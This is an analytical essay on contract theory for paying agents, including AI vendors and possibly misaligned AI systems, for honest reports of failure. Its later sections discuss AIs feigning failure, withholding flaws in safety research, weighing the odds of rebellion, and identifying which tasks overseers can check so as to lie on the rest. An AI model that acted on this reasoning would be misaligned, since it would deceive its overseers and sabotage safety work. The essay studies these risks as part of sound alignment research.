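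A penalty replaces failure pay one for one. Suppose the agent leaves a deposit of 20, which it loses if an audit exposes a false claim. With *p* = 0.5, failure pay falls to zero, the bonus to 20 and average pay to 16. An honest agent always gets its deposit back if the audits make no mistakes, but an agent with no money cannot leave a deposit in the first place.

A false claim is a gamble, so the principal can pay a risk-averse agent less to report honestly. When the principal audits half the claims, an agent with *r* = 0.05 needs failure pay of only about 10 and a bonus of about 31, so average pay falls from 36 to 27.

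An agent is much harder to pay if it can also hide a success and sell it elsewhere. If it could sell the success for 60, *b* would have to exceed *f* by 60 instead of 20. If the principal audits each success claim with probability one half and there is no penalty, *f* must then be 60 and *b* 120, which is more than a success is worth. A deposit of 60 would bring *f* back to zero and *b* to 60, leaving the principal with 32. Without a deposit, the principal needs more frequent audits or some way to check reports of failure as well.

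### Will the principal carry out the audits?

If the scheme works, every report is honest, so auditing wastes money. Border and Sobel point out that their principal has a further reason not to audit, because it would owe the honest agent a refund. They assume that the principal can commit in advance to auditing. If the agent doubts that commitment, it has no reason to be honest.

Under the contract with a deposit of 20, a bonus of 20 and no failure pay, exposing a false claim is worth 40 to the principal, because it saves the bonus and keeps the deposit. If an audit costs 4, the principal is willing to audit only if at least one success claim in ten is false. In equilibrium, agents that fail claim success 44% of the time, which makes one success claim in ten false, and the principal audits half of all success claims. The principal keeps 62.2 on average, compared with 62.4 if it could commit.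 The financial loss is tiny, but the principal can no longer assume that a success claim is true. If an audit costs 10, the principal would not audit even if every agent that failed claimed success, unless some agents had also stopped working.

In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) lets the principal redesign the contract around this problem, so that the agent has a reason to comply and the principal has a reason to audit. Some noncompliance remains. Audits are more likely than they would be if the principal could commit to them, because the contract has to make auditing worthwhile for the principal.

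One solution is to take the decision to audit away from the principal. Townsend imagined a machine, such as an urn, that both sides know will select reports for audit with the agreed probabilities. A payment platform could do this with a program that draws claims at random and charges for the audits in advance. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that delegates tax audits to a manager, and pays the manager according to publicly observable totals, can do as well as one with full commitment. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, which picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it never learns enough to be sure that an audit would be pointless.

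An agent can try to bribe an outside auditor. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be completely useless when the principal cannot commit, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not help. But having the principal do the audits is risky for the agent if the principal keeps forfeited deposits, because the principal then profits from declaring good work false.

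### Small lies and limited penalties

The schemes so far assume that an audit always exposes a lie. *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information* (Roger, 2012) studies audits that are more like sampling and are less likely to expose a small exaggeration than a large one. At worst, the agent receives nothing.

Suppose the principal pays 0.2 for each percentage point of the job the agent claims to have finished, and each point of exaggeration raises the chance of being caught by two percentage points. An agent that has finished 10% has earned 2. Claiming one more point would gain it 0.2 and risk about 2% of its pay, or 0.04, so it exaggerates. An agent that has finished 80% would gain the same 0.2 but risk 0.32, so it reports honestly. Agents exaggerate only if they have finished less than half the job, and an agent that has done nothing claims 25%.

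Agents therefore lie mostly when their outcomes are worst, because they then have the least to lose. In this example, a fixed payment of 10 on top of the 0.2 per point would make everyone honest, because even an agent that had achieved nothing would have something to lose. In Roger's model, however, the best contract never pays enough to prevent all lying. He also finds that steeper pay requires more accurate audits, since it increases the gain from lying as well as from effort. Earlier work had treated stronger incentives and closer checking as substitutes.

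Roger disagrees with Mookherjee and Png partly about which payments are realistic. In their model, the principal can pay a separate reward for proven honesty, which keeps the problem of effort apart from the problem of reporting. Roger objects that this reward may have to be arbitrarily large, and that executives' contracts do not usually include a bonus for not misleading shareholders. The second objection seems weaker for AI services, where a vendor and a customer can write new terms and a platform can apply them automatically. The size of the reward is a limit for both executives and AI services.

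### When lying is costly

Lying may also take effort or money even if nobody checks, because the agent may have to hide money or build a fake result that looks real at first glance. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) shows that payments can then vary with the outcome. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that prevents falsification has a constant payment when outcomes are low and one that rises with the outcome when outcomes are high. The best contract overall may tolerate some falsification, because preventing all of it can cost more than it is worth.

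For example, if it costs a firm 0.3 to hide each unit of earnings, the principal can collect a 30% share without audits, because hiding a unit saves the firm no more than it costs. The principal could not collect the 51% share without audits.

The principal can also audit success claims less often when they are expensive to fake. Suppose an agent in the running example must spend 15 to fake a convincing success. With an audit chance of 25% and a bonus of 20, a false claim brings it 0.75 × 20 − 15 = 0, so the principal needs no failure pay. When faking was free, the same audit chance required failure pay of 60. If faking costs only 5, the audit chance has to rise to 75% to deter lying without failure pay. A principal can gain by asking for evidence that is expensive to fabricate, such as software that runs on the principal's own machines. A written summary is little use because a language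 model can produce one for almost nothing.

### Paying for a second evaluation

Recent work applies these ideas to AI vendors that may secretly run a cheaper model than the customer paid for. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) considers a customer buying code, who can compile it at almost no cost to get a rough idea of its quality and then pay a skilled programmer to inspect it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops the model and gives similar examples, such as checking the length of an answer before paying someone to assess it, or running a small set of tests before a larger one. The contract specifies which results of the first check lead to an inspection and how much the vendor receives in each case.

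The cost of inspection can cancel the customer's entire gain. In an example from both papers, a cheap model costs the vendor nothing and is worth nothing to the customer, while a good model costs 1 and is worth 2. The free check gives the same result for both, and a full inspection costs 1. To get the good model, the customer must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the vendor, which leaves it with no net gain. A contract without inspection also leaves it with no net gain, even though the good model is worth 1 more than it costs.

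Random inspection seems to solve this with almost no inspection cost. The customer can inspect 1% of the time and pay 100 if the inspection confirms the good model. The vendor still receives 1 on average, inspections cost 0.01 on average, and the customer keeps 0.99. The customer would keep even more by inspecting 0.1% of the time and paying 1,000. Saig and colleagues prove that no best contract exists, because the customer can always gain by inspecting less often and paying more. Border and Sobel limited refunds for the same reason.

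This also qualifies the figures for failure pay, which are for the case where a success claim earns the same bonus with or without an audit. If the principal instead audits half the success claims and pays 40 only when an audit confirms one, a false claim earns nothing. A risk-neutral agent then works and reports honestly without any failure pay, and average pay is back to 16. But an agent that works has only a 40% chance of being paid, because it may fail or its success may not be audited. To an agent with *r* = 0.05, a 40% chance of any bonus, however large, is worth at most −20 × ln(0.6) ≈ 10.2. Effort costs 12, so this agent won't work for any bonus paid this way.

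Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists if either the customer cannot commit to inspection probabilities or the payment after an inspection can never exceed the payment without one. They justify the second restriction by arguing that inspecting code more closely tends to reveal bugs and so reduce the payment. In the running example, this restriction restores the bonus of 40 and failure pay of 20. In the example with two models, it again leaves the customer with nothing, although random inspection helps in some other cases.

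The best contract can also be hard to compute. With many possible models and no special structure, even getting within a constant factor of the best result is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in all large cases. The problem becomes manageable if the vendor has only a few models to choose from, or if the two evaluations are independent given the model. In the independent case, a customer who wants the most expensive model needs to pay for only one combination of results.

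In these models, the first evaluation depends on the vendor's choice of AI model and on chance, and the vendor cannot write it directly. A customer who uses the agent's own claim of success as the first evaluation also has to satisfy the honesty condition. A report of failure comes with no code to compile or answer to assess, so the second evaluation would probably have to be another attempt at the task. That attempt might pay for itself by producing the missing result, but it would be weak evidence against the first agent, since even an honest attempt fails one time in five in the running example.

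## Theory: milestones, delayed payment and dismissal

Instead of auditing an agent's report, a principal can sometimes ask for progress reports before the task is over, or withhold payment until events show whether a report was true. An agent that hopes for more work also risks losing that work if it is caught misreporting.

### Early warning

An agent often knows halfway through a task that it is going badly. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) modelled an agent that chooses how hard to work and then privately learns the probability of success. The agent reports this forecast to the principal, who decides whether to continue. Both are risk-neutral, the agent's pay cannot fall below a set minimum, and both can verify the outcome of a finished task.

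A principal need not pay extra for honest warnings if it uses them only for measures that do not affect the outcome, such as lining up a substitute. It can pay the same bonus for success whatever the agent forecasts, so the agent gains nothing by hiding bad news.

If the principal cancels a task after the agent warns of failure, nobody learns how the task would have ended. The agent also loses its chance of a bonus, so the principal has to pay it for the warning. Levitt and Snyder found that pay after a cancellation should lie between the pay for a success and the pay for a failure without warning.

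The running example can show what this costs. Suppose that once the agent has done its part, it learns that the chance of success is 90%, 30% or 10%, and the principal must spend 35 to finish the task. An agent that worked gets these forecasts 85%, 10% and 5% of the time, and an agent that idled gets them 5%, 30% and 65% of the time, so their overall chances of success are still 80% and 20%. Not counting the agent's pay, the principal loses 5 on average by finishing a task with a 30% chance of success, and 25 by finishing one with a 10% chance.

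| Forecasts that lead to cancellation | Bonus for success | Pay after cancellation | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | None needed | 16 | 29 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 16 | 30.25 |
| 10% and 30% | 25 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 26.5 |

An agent with a 10% chance of earning a bonus of 20 expects 2 from keeping quiet, so a payment of 2 is enough to make it report that the task will probably fail. An agent with a 30% chance needs 30% of the bonus. The principal must then pay agents with a 10% chance the same amount, since they could claim to have a 30% chance. An idle agent would collect this payment 95% of the time, so the bonus must also rise to keep the agent working. Cancelling the tasks with a 30% chance saves 0.5 on average but adds 4.25 to pay, so the principal does better to let them continue. Levitt and Snyder likewise found that the principal should commit to finishing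 some tasks that it expects to lose money on.

That commitment is hard to keep, because a principal that hears "30%" will want to cancel. One solution is to let the agent decide. With a bonus of 20 and cancellation pay of 2, the agent stops when its chance of success is 10% and continues when it is 30%, because continuing then earns it 6 on average. If the principal keeps the decision and demands the full forecast, it gets the result in the last row of the table, and would do better not to ask for a forecast at all.

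Levitt and Snyder had only anecdotal evidence, such as honour codes that punish people less if they come forward. They also observed that outside auditors can report bad news freely because they did not cause it. Similarly, a customer could ask a separate AI agent with no bonus at stake whether a task is still worth finishing.

### Progress that only the agent can see

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, but both sides see the second, which completes the project. The agent can divert the funding to its own use instead of working, and then no breakthrough arrives.

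They begin with a project that needs only one breakthrough. The best contract sets a deadline and pays a reward that shrinks as the deadline approaches. If breakthroughs arrive at rate λ while the agent works, a breakthrough is worth Π, funding costs *c* per day and the agent gains φ per day by diverting it, the best deadline is

*T* = (1/λ) × ln((λΠ − *c*)/φ).

Suppose a breakthrough is worth 100 and takes 10 days of work on average, funding costs 2 a day, and diverting that funding is worth 1 a day to the agent. The deadline is then about 21 days, and the reward falls from about 31 on the first day to 10 on the last. An agent that works has an 87.5% chance of finishing in time. The principal abandons the other 12.5% of projects, even though they are still worth funding, because each extra day would give the agent another day's funding to divert.

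When a project needs two breakthroughs, a single deadline works badly. An agent that has not made the first breakthrough five days before the deadline has only a 9% chance of making both. A reward of 20 is therefore worth less than 2 to the agent, while diverting the funds for five days is worth 5, so it stops working and diverts the funds. The principal cannot solve this by dismissing agents that report no progress, because every agent would then report progress.

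The principal can, however, pay an agent to admit that it has made no breakthrough. Five days before the deadline, the principal asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says no, the principal ends the project and pays it 5. An agent without a breakthrough has no reason to lie, since lying and diverting the funds would get it no more than 5. An agent with a breakthrough would rather continue, provided the reward is large enough to keep it working. The principal spends 5 instead of 10 and loses no work, because the agent would not have worked anyway. This payment for admitting failure needs no audit and does not weaken effort, since it only replaces money the agent could already divert.

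Green and Taylor show that the principal can do even better by keeping the agent at work, because the project may still succeed. In the best contract, the principal asks for a report at a "soft" deadline. An agent that reports progress gets a short, fixed time to finish. An agent that reports none goes on probation, during which the principal ends the project at random, with the same probability each day. If the fixed time is eight days, probation also lasts eight days on average unless the agent makes progress. An agent that has made no progress therefore gains nothing by claiming it has, while an agent that has made progress prefers the certain eight days.

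The principal also gains by making progress reports slightly costly for the agent to submit, and loses by preventing the agent from learning about its own progress. But in the model, both sides know the project can be completed. If the task may be impossible, as with many tasks that AI agents report as failed, a long period without reported progress is also evidence that the principal should end the project.

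Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study a contractor that reports setbacks its sponsor cannot confirm. These reports are closer to reports of failure. When the contractor reports a setback late in the project, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A project can therefore run far over schedule and still be cancelled. If the sponsor cannot commit to choosing at random, it gives the contractor more time.

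### Faked successes and failed experiments

In Green and Taylor's model, the agent cannot fake the final breakthrough, but in Klein's *The importance of being honest* (2016) it can. The principal wants the agent to explore a hypothesis that may be false, and the agent can work honestly, do nothing, or use a known method to produce fake successes. Klein finds that the fake method either makes it impossible to pay for honesty or adds nothing to the cost of doing so. When paying for honesty is possible, the principal should commit to rewarding later successes, even though it cares only about the first, because an honest success makes the agent more optimistic about producing others and a fake one does not.

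For example, suppose the hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false. An honest test succeeds 80% of the time if it is true and never if it is false, while a trick produces an apparent success 50% of the time either way. If the principal pays for one success, the trick is better for the agent, since honest work succeeds only 40% of the time. If the principal pays only for two successes in a row, honest work earns the reward 32% of the time and the trick only 25%. If the trick works 60% of the time, the principal has to require three successes in a row. If it works more than 80% of the time, honest work is less likely to earn the reward however many successes the principal requires.

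A customer can apply this to an AI agent that claims to have fixed a piece of software. A real fix should usually pass tests written later, while hard-coded answers should usually fail them. The customer should therefore hold back part of the fee until those tests have been run.

An honest experiment can also fail because the hypothesis is false, and that may be useful to know. Green and Taylor note that paying an agent after failure is usually a mistake in models of this kind, because it weakens the incentive to work. The argument changes when the principal can see that the agent ran the experiments but does not know how capable it is. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2020) study contracts for agents that privately know how efficient they are at experimenting.

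Paying for failure can help separate capable agents from less capable ones. Suppose capable agents fail 20% of the time, less capable agents fail 60% of the time, and the principal must pay the less capable ones 12 on average. If it pays them only when they succeed, it must pay 30 per success, and a capable agent that pretends to be less capable collects 24 on average. If it pays them only when they fail, it must pay 20 per failure, and the pretender collects only 4 on average. The principal can then pay capable agents less to be honest about their ability. This works only if agents cannot fail on purpose, since an agent paid 20 for failing and nothing for succeeding has an incentive to fail.

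### Dismissal

If an agent expects more work, the principal can threaten to withhold it. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) built a theory of lending on this threat, in which the lender cannot verify a firm's profits but can refuse to fund the firm again.

Suppose the agent holds the output, owes the principal 30 after a success, and values the continued relationship at 60. If the principal ends the relationship with probability *q* after a report of failure, an agent that lies about a success saves 30 and loses 60*q* on average. Lying therefore stops being profitable when *q* reaches 50%.

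The principal checks nothing, so it treats honest and dishonest reports alike. If an agent fails 20% of the time even when it works, 10% of relationships end after each job although nobody lied. That costs the agent 6 per job on average, as much as auditing every failure report at 30 each. The principal may also lose a good supplier. Audits are therefore better if they cost less than 30.

The same threat discourages idling. An idle agent fails 80% of the time, so it loses the relationship 40% of the time, compared with 10% if it works. Avoiding that extra risk is worth 18 to the agent, more than the 12 it saves by not working.

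The threat of dismissal deters lying only if the agent values future work enough. An agent that values the relationship at less than 30 will lie even if a failure report always leads to dismissal, and an agent on its last job loses nothing by being dismissed. The principal must therefore leave the agent enough profit on later jobs that it wants to keep them. A firm that sells AI services can fear losing a customer, but a model that runs once on a single task usually has no later job to lose.

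A 50% chance of dismissal is also a harsh response to one failure after years of good results. DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) study a lasting relationship in which the agent can divert cash at any time. Their contract tracks how much the agent can expect to earn in future. Good reported results raise this amount and poor ones lower it, and the relationship ends only when it falls to what the agent could get elsewhere. They show that a credit line, combined with debt and equity, can implement this contract. A firm that reports a shortfall draws on its credit and loses its funding only when the credit runs out. An honest failure therefore uses up some of the agent's credit, which later successes can restore.

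If the principal receives the output, the threat of dismissal can encourage overclaiming instead. Sun (2024) studies an agent that can pay to hide bad news from an evaluator who decides whether and when to fire it. If hiding the news costs little, a principal that readily dismisses agents for failure should expect some failures to go unreported.

### Fewer checks as trust grows

Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Trust with Evidence*, models a principal that combines dismissal with audits. The principal pays a fixed wage, so it cannot use bonuses. In each period the agent can make an effort to find out which of two answers is correct, then gives one. It dislikes the effort and prefers one answer whatever the facts. Ahmadzadeh's example is a visa officer who must study each application and may be prejudiced for or against some applicants. An AI vendor on a fixed monthly fee might similarly prefer to answer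 that a task cannot be done.

The principal can pay to check whether the agent did the work and what it found. It can also lighten the agent's workload or fire it. If a check exposes a shirker, the principal fires it. When the agent has no preference between the answers, it works if

chance of a check × value of the relationship after passing a check ≥ cost of effort,

with the value discounted because it lies in the future. If effort costs 12 and the relationship is worth 60, the principal must check 20% of the time. If it is worth 120, a 10% chance is enough.

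Passing a check makes the relationship more valuable to the agent, so the principal can check less often afterwards. At first the principal checks both answers, because an agent with little to lose might skip the work and give either one. Later it checks only the answer the agent prefers. A customer following this rule would begin by checking some of a new vendor's reports of success and some of its reports of failure. Once the customer trusted the vendor to do the work, it would check only the reports of failure, if those were the ones the vendor was tempted to give.

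The principal rewards a good record by letting the agent do less work. The promise of an easier period after, say, five passed checks makes the relationship more valuable to the agent at every earlier stage. The principal therefore saves on checks in all of those stages but bears the cost of the idle period only once. Ahmadzadeh proves that some reduction in workload is worthwhile however cheap the checks are, although the agent must pass more of them first when they are cheap.

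An honest agent may still be fired. If its preference for one answer is strong compared with the cost of effort, the principal lowers the agent's prospects each time it gives that answer and no check follows, and fires it after enough such answers in a row. A truthful vendor that happened to receive a run of impossible tasks could lose its customer this way.

A principal that can commit to its promises will sometimes keep paying an agent's wage after letting it stop working permanently. Without that commitment, the principal would fire an agent it expected never to work again, so it can credibly promise only a lighter workload.

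The model also assumes that an agent that worked has evidence of its work and that an idle agent has none. A secure log might provide this evidence for an AI agent. The promise of less work should appeal to a vendor on a fixed fee, because the vendor would save computation, but it may not appeal to the AI model itself.

### Payment when the truth comes out

Sometimes the principal cannot check a report when it arrives but can check it against later events. *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) models an agent that can pay to investigate a question and then reports an answer. If the truth eventually becomes known and payment can depend on it, the best contract pays the agent only when its report matches the truth.

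Suppose a customer asks whether a task is feasible, and both sides think the probability is 70%. The agent can find out for certain by investigating, at a cost of 12. If it guesses "feasible" instead, it will be right 70% of the time, so investigating earns it extra pay only in the other 30% of cases. A correct report of "infeasible" must therefore pay at least 12/0.3 = 40. By the same reasoning, a correct report of "feasible" must pay at least 12/0.7 ≈ 17. At these minimums, average pay is 24, twice the cost of the investigation. The customer pays more than twice as much for a correct report of "infeasible" because that answer is harder to get right by guessing.

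When there are more possible answers, guessing is less attractive, so the customer can pay less to keep the agent honest. With ten equally likely answers, the customer needs to pay only about 13.3 on average.

Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, reach a similar rule by starting with a share of output. In their example, an investor asks an adviser to choose between a safe asset that pays 5 and a risky one that pays 10 if its price rises and 0 if it falls. If the adviser receives 20% of the output, it gets 1 for choosing the safe asset and either 2 or 0 for the risky one. When the price rises, the adviser gets at least 1 whichever asset it chose. The investor can deduct that 1 without changing the adviser's incentives, because the adviser doesn't control the price. The adviser then earns 1 if its choice was right and nothing if it was wrong. In the same way,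 a customer can stop an AI vendor from profiting merely because a task turned out to be easy.

Later evidence may also be wrong. If it is right about whether the task was feasible only 90% of the time, average pay in the feasibility example rises from 24 to 28, and at 70% accuracy it rises to about 47. The payments have to grow because an honest agent sometimes goes unpaid and an agent that guessed wrongly sometimes gets paid.

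Shao and Fang also consider feedback that falls on a scale, such as the value of a portfolio. Their contract pays a fixed amount if the feedback is within a range around what the principal would expect if the report were true. A narrower range makes a false report less likely to earn the payment, but requires a larger payment. As the largest permitted payment grows, the cost of the contract approaches that of the best contract that ensures honesty.

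With noisy feedback, the principal may prefer to tolerate a lie. In one of Shao and Fang's examples, the principal is not harmed if the agent reports the second of four possible states when the first is true. The principal must pay at least 1.67 on average to ensure honesty, but only about 1.59 if it allows this false report. If every false report would harm the principal enough, the best contract ensures honesty.

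These contracts make little provision for an agent that tried and learned nothing. In Shao and Fang's model, an investigation can fail, but the agent must still name an answer, so it names the one most likely to earn the payment. The principal cannot tell this guess from a finding. If the principal wants agents to report "I could not find out", it has to pay for that report as well, but an agent that did no work can send the same report.

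Later events can refute a report that a task is impossible more easily than they can confirm it. If someone else completes the task, it was possible, but if nobody does, that may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. A customer could promise failure pay after a year if nobody has solved the task by then. This works like a random audit whose probability is the chance that someone solves the task within the year when it is possible. A later, more capable model could make attempts at the task cheap, but its success would not prove that the earlier agent was dishonest.

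Delaying payment also raises the amount the principal has to pay. If the agent values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today, the average payment has to rise from 24 to about 26.7. Doubt about being paid can raise it far more. Shao and Fang assume that the principal always keeps its word. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will, a contract that promises 24 on average is worth 12 to an agent that investigates, which just covers the cost of investigating. Guessing is worth 6 and costs nothing, so the agent guesses. To restore the agent's incentive to investigate, the principal would have to double the payments or make its promise more credible, for instance by leaving the money with a third party. This doubt is a greater obstacle for AI systems because they cannot sue over an unpaid fee.

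## Proposals to pay AI systems themselves

Researchers who propose paying AI systems for honest work with money, computing power or other goods mainly have in mind misaligned systems, whose goals are not the ones their developers intended. Payment gives such a system something to gain from doing good work, even when that work would let people correct it. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the system does not need to have feelings for this to work.

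Much of the work people want from AI systems is hard to evaluate, such as research on making later AI systems safe. Suppose a developer offers a payment for finding a flaw in a safety method, and the AI replies that it searched and found nothing. An honest AI may well fail at this task, but a misaligned one may send the same reply to conceal a flaw it found. If the developer pays only for success, an honest AI that was unlucky gets nothing, but if the developer also pays for failure, a misaligned AI can collect the money and still withhold the flaw.

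In the running example, an agent idles to avoid an effort cost of 12, but this motive may be weak or absent in AI. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that developers can probably train AIs whose preferences do not depend on how hard they work. A misaligned AI's main reason to feign failure would then be to protect its chance of getting what it wants later.

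### Four ways to set the payment

The researcher Lukas Finnveden compares four payment structures and ranks pay for labour, which works like a wage, last. He expects only a minority of the benefits of these deals to come from ongoing work. Most would come from key pieces of information, especially about how misaligned the models are, and an hourly rate would poorly reflect the value of that information.

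Finnveden prefers negotiated pay where it is possible, with the developer and the AI agreeing on terms in advance and the developer keeping its promises. They could agree on failure pay for a task that both expect to be hard, although the AI could still accept the deal, do nothing and report failure. An AI may be unable to negotiate in advance, or may fear that asking for a deal will expose it as misaligned. Finnveden therefore also wants developers to make a standing promise, which could take either of two forms.

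One proposal is to pay for results, for instance a fixed fraction of the value that the AI created. That value is hard to determine because it depends on what it is compared with. An AI that reveals a plot it was part of creates a great deal of value compared with carrying out the plot, but perhaps none compared with never having existed. Finnveden prefers specific offers, such as letting an AI decide how to spend $1 billion, within safe limits, if it provides convincing evidence of its own misalignment.

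The other is to pay the AI enough that it does not regret helping. This would cover any action the AI took because it reasonably believed the action would help, provided people would have welcomed the attempt beforehand. An AI that tried a promising approach and failed should therefore qualify. But the developer has to know why the AI acted and what it gave up. Finnveden also thinks the rule is unfair, because a ruthless AI gives up more by cooperating than one with scruples, and so is paid more. In the worst case, AIs could gain by adopting more aggressive goals.

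| Payment structure | After an honest failure | After a feigned failure | What people need to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for labour | Full pay | Full pay | Time or computation spent |
| Negotiated pay | Whatever the two sides agreed | The same, unless a check exposes the pretence | Whatever the terms depend on |
| Pay for results | Nothing | Nothing | The value of the result |
| Enough to avoid regret | Compensation for what the AI gave up | Nothing, if people discover the pretence | The AI's reasons and preferences |

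If people can recognise a success, paying for results is the simplest way to discourage feigned failure, because an AI that pretends to fail doesn't get paid.

### What people can check at once

Pan separates goods that people can verify immediately from goods that they can verify only later. She is most hopeful about evidence of misalignment, some of which people can check immediately. For example, a developer could ask a retired model to point out where its copies had sabotaged safety research. Some useful work takes longer to assess, and people can probably verify a promise not to seize power only in retrospect, unless they also remove the AI's means of breaking it.

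When people have to wait for an AI to do its part of a deal, the deal's value depends on whether the AI follows through. It may not, because some models behave as if they had different goals in different contexts. The copy that accepts a deal may therefore act quite differently from the copy that does the work. Pan considers this a minor problem when the AI hands over something people can check immediately, because it then has no promise left to keep.

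She also suggests that if an underperforming AI produces a few high-scoring answers that people can check, developers can train it on those answers to improve its general performance. Finnveden similarly expects that a few good examples could train other systems. A developer could then pay for a small number of proven successes without having to judge every failure.

Paying for confessions raises a similar problem, because a misaligned AI may have no convincing proof that it is misaligned. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal recommends paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. The smaller payment resembles failure pay, and any AI could claim it, including an aligned one. Forethought expects an aligned AI to spend its money on things that people value anyway, so paying one by mistake might not cost much.

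### The price of cooperation

How much people have to pay an AI depends on what it could gain by refusing the deal. Forethought considers an AI that thinks a rebellion against human control has a 50% chance of success. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people must offer it more than half the universe, even if it fully trusts them to pay.

Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion, the attitude to risk used earlier to price the agent's risk premium. Its main example is the utility function

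*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. Utility is 0 at zero wealth, 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394. It never exceeds 1, even for an AI that owns everything.

Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and it sees a 51% chance that people will pay the sum *x* they have promised. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5 × 1,

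which means *x* > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. The AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe because $394 already brings it 98% of the highest possible utility, so it cares mostly about which outcome is more likely.

If *p* is the chance of payment and *s* the chance of a successful rebellion, the smallest sufficient payment is

*x* = 100 × ln(*p*/(*p* − *s*)).

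With *s* at 50%, the payment falls to $179 if the AI puts the chance of payment at 60%, and to $81 if it puts that chance at 90%. If it puts that chance at 50% or less, no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts that its proposal fails for an AI that is almost certain to win, and aims to make deals with earlier, weaker systems that could help people align later ones.

A common objection is that payments make a misaligned AI more powerful. Forethought replies that a present value of $394 is only about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, and that AIs will probably be running companies and advising leaders anyway. This reply is persuasive for payments of 10 cents a day. But Forethought also recommends paying every running copy, and paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum in case people have misjudged the AI. At a thousand times the minimum,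 a million copies would together receive $100 million a day. People could vet what the copies buy, but stricter vetting would make the money worth less to the copies.

More risk aversion would lower the price further but cause a different problem. In Forethought's example, an AI that is too risk-averse would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than accept a 51% chance of $394. A guaranteed payment for reporting failure would likewise tempt it to take a small sum now instead of working for a larger, less certain one.

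### Work that is hard to evaluate

Forethought suggests four ways to handle work whose quality people cannot judge. People can delay payment until they are able to judge the work, or audit parts of it in depth. They can also have an AI with different weights (the parameters set during training) criticise the work in a debate, or try to make the AI that did the work uncertain about how well they can evaluate it.

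Its worked example uses delayed payment. Good work would reduce the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to zero, and the AI again sees a 51% chance that people will pay. The required present value is still about $393. If the payment comes after five years and the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, the promised sum is

393.2 × 1.1⁵ ≈ $633.

This calculation assumes that bad work earns nothing. Forethought's general condition is that payment for good work must be more likely than either a successful rebellion or payment for bad work. Failure pay can easily violate this condition. If an AI that can do the work would be paid the same for claiming that it tried and failed, it can make that claim and keep its chance of rebelling. If it does not rebel successfully, it still collects the payment, unless people refuse to pay or a later check exposes it. With Forethought's probabilities,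 no payment is large enough to make the AI do the work unless the check would expose at least 96% of feigned failures.

Payment is much more promising if the AI trusts people more and expects less from rebellion. If it believes it has a 90% chance of being paid and a 10% chance of rebelling successfully, a large enough payment can work as long as the check exposes more than about 1.2% of feigned failures. If the check exposes 10%, a payment with a present value of $88 is enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would have to be offered 58% of the universe.

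Even a weak check can be useful, but somebody has to be able to carry it out. Tom Davidson's *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* (2023), which argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement, proposes paying AIs after a "singularity", a period of explosive technological progress. By then, verifying that they cooperated would take very few resources. Finnveden also hopes that much more advanced technology could establish whether an AI really did its best. A failure report needs that kind of check, because a later success by someone else shows only that the task was possible. Whether anyone will ever be able to carry out such a check is speculative.

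Audits and debates are less suited to failure reports because neither is likely to reveal that the AI withheld a better idea. But if a rival AI shows how to do the task, people at least get the answer they wanted.

### Can uncertainty replace a check?

Pan suggests that an AI's uncertainty about what people can check may be enough to keep it honest. The figures above give this some support, since a risk-averse AI that sees even a 10% chance of exposure may cooperate for a modest sum. But Pan herself objects that a capable AI will know what people can check.

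Another part of her argument strengthens this objection. To explain how an AI could come to trust an offer, Pan imagines one that does AI research inside a company and knows the field well enough to judge how hard the evidence for the offer would be to fake. But an AI with that expertise should also have a good idea of which failures its developers can investigate. Suppose they can expose feigned failure on one task in ten. An AI that can identify that task will be honest on it and can safely feign failure on the other nine, instead of facing a 10% risk of exposure every time.

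Even an expert AI cannot predict which reports people will audit if they choose at random, though this matters only if an audit could expose the lie. It also cannot be sure what people will discover in the next ten years. Pan's suggestion therefore works best with delayed payment, where the AI has to guess at future methods. Bluffing about present methods is riskier, because an AI that sees through the bluff has reason to doubt the promise of payment too.

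### Wage or payment by results

Forethought proposes paying AI systems an early lump sum for a single act such as revealing misalignment, a wage for ongoing work, and a later lump sum for work that is hard to evaluate.

If an AI is risk-averse, paying it a wage for honest effort, whatever the result, costs less than paying it only for success. For example, an AI might believe that a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and that there is a 90% chance people will pay, and its task might succeed 80% of the time with honest effort. If people could see its effort, they would need to offer a wage of $81. If they paid only for success, its chance of being paid would fall to 72% and they would need to offer $119, or $95 per attempt on average. With Forethought's figure of 51% for the chance that people will pay, the AI's chance of being paid for success would be about 41%. No payment for success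 would then be enough, because a rebellion would be more likely to succeed, but a wage of $394 would still be enough.

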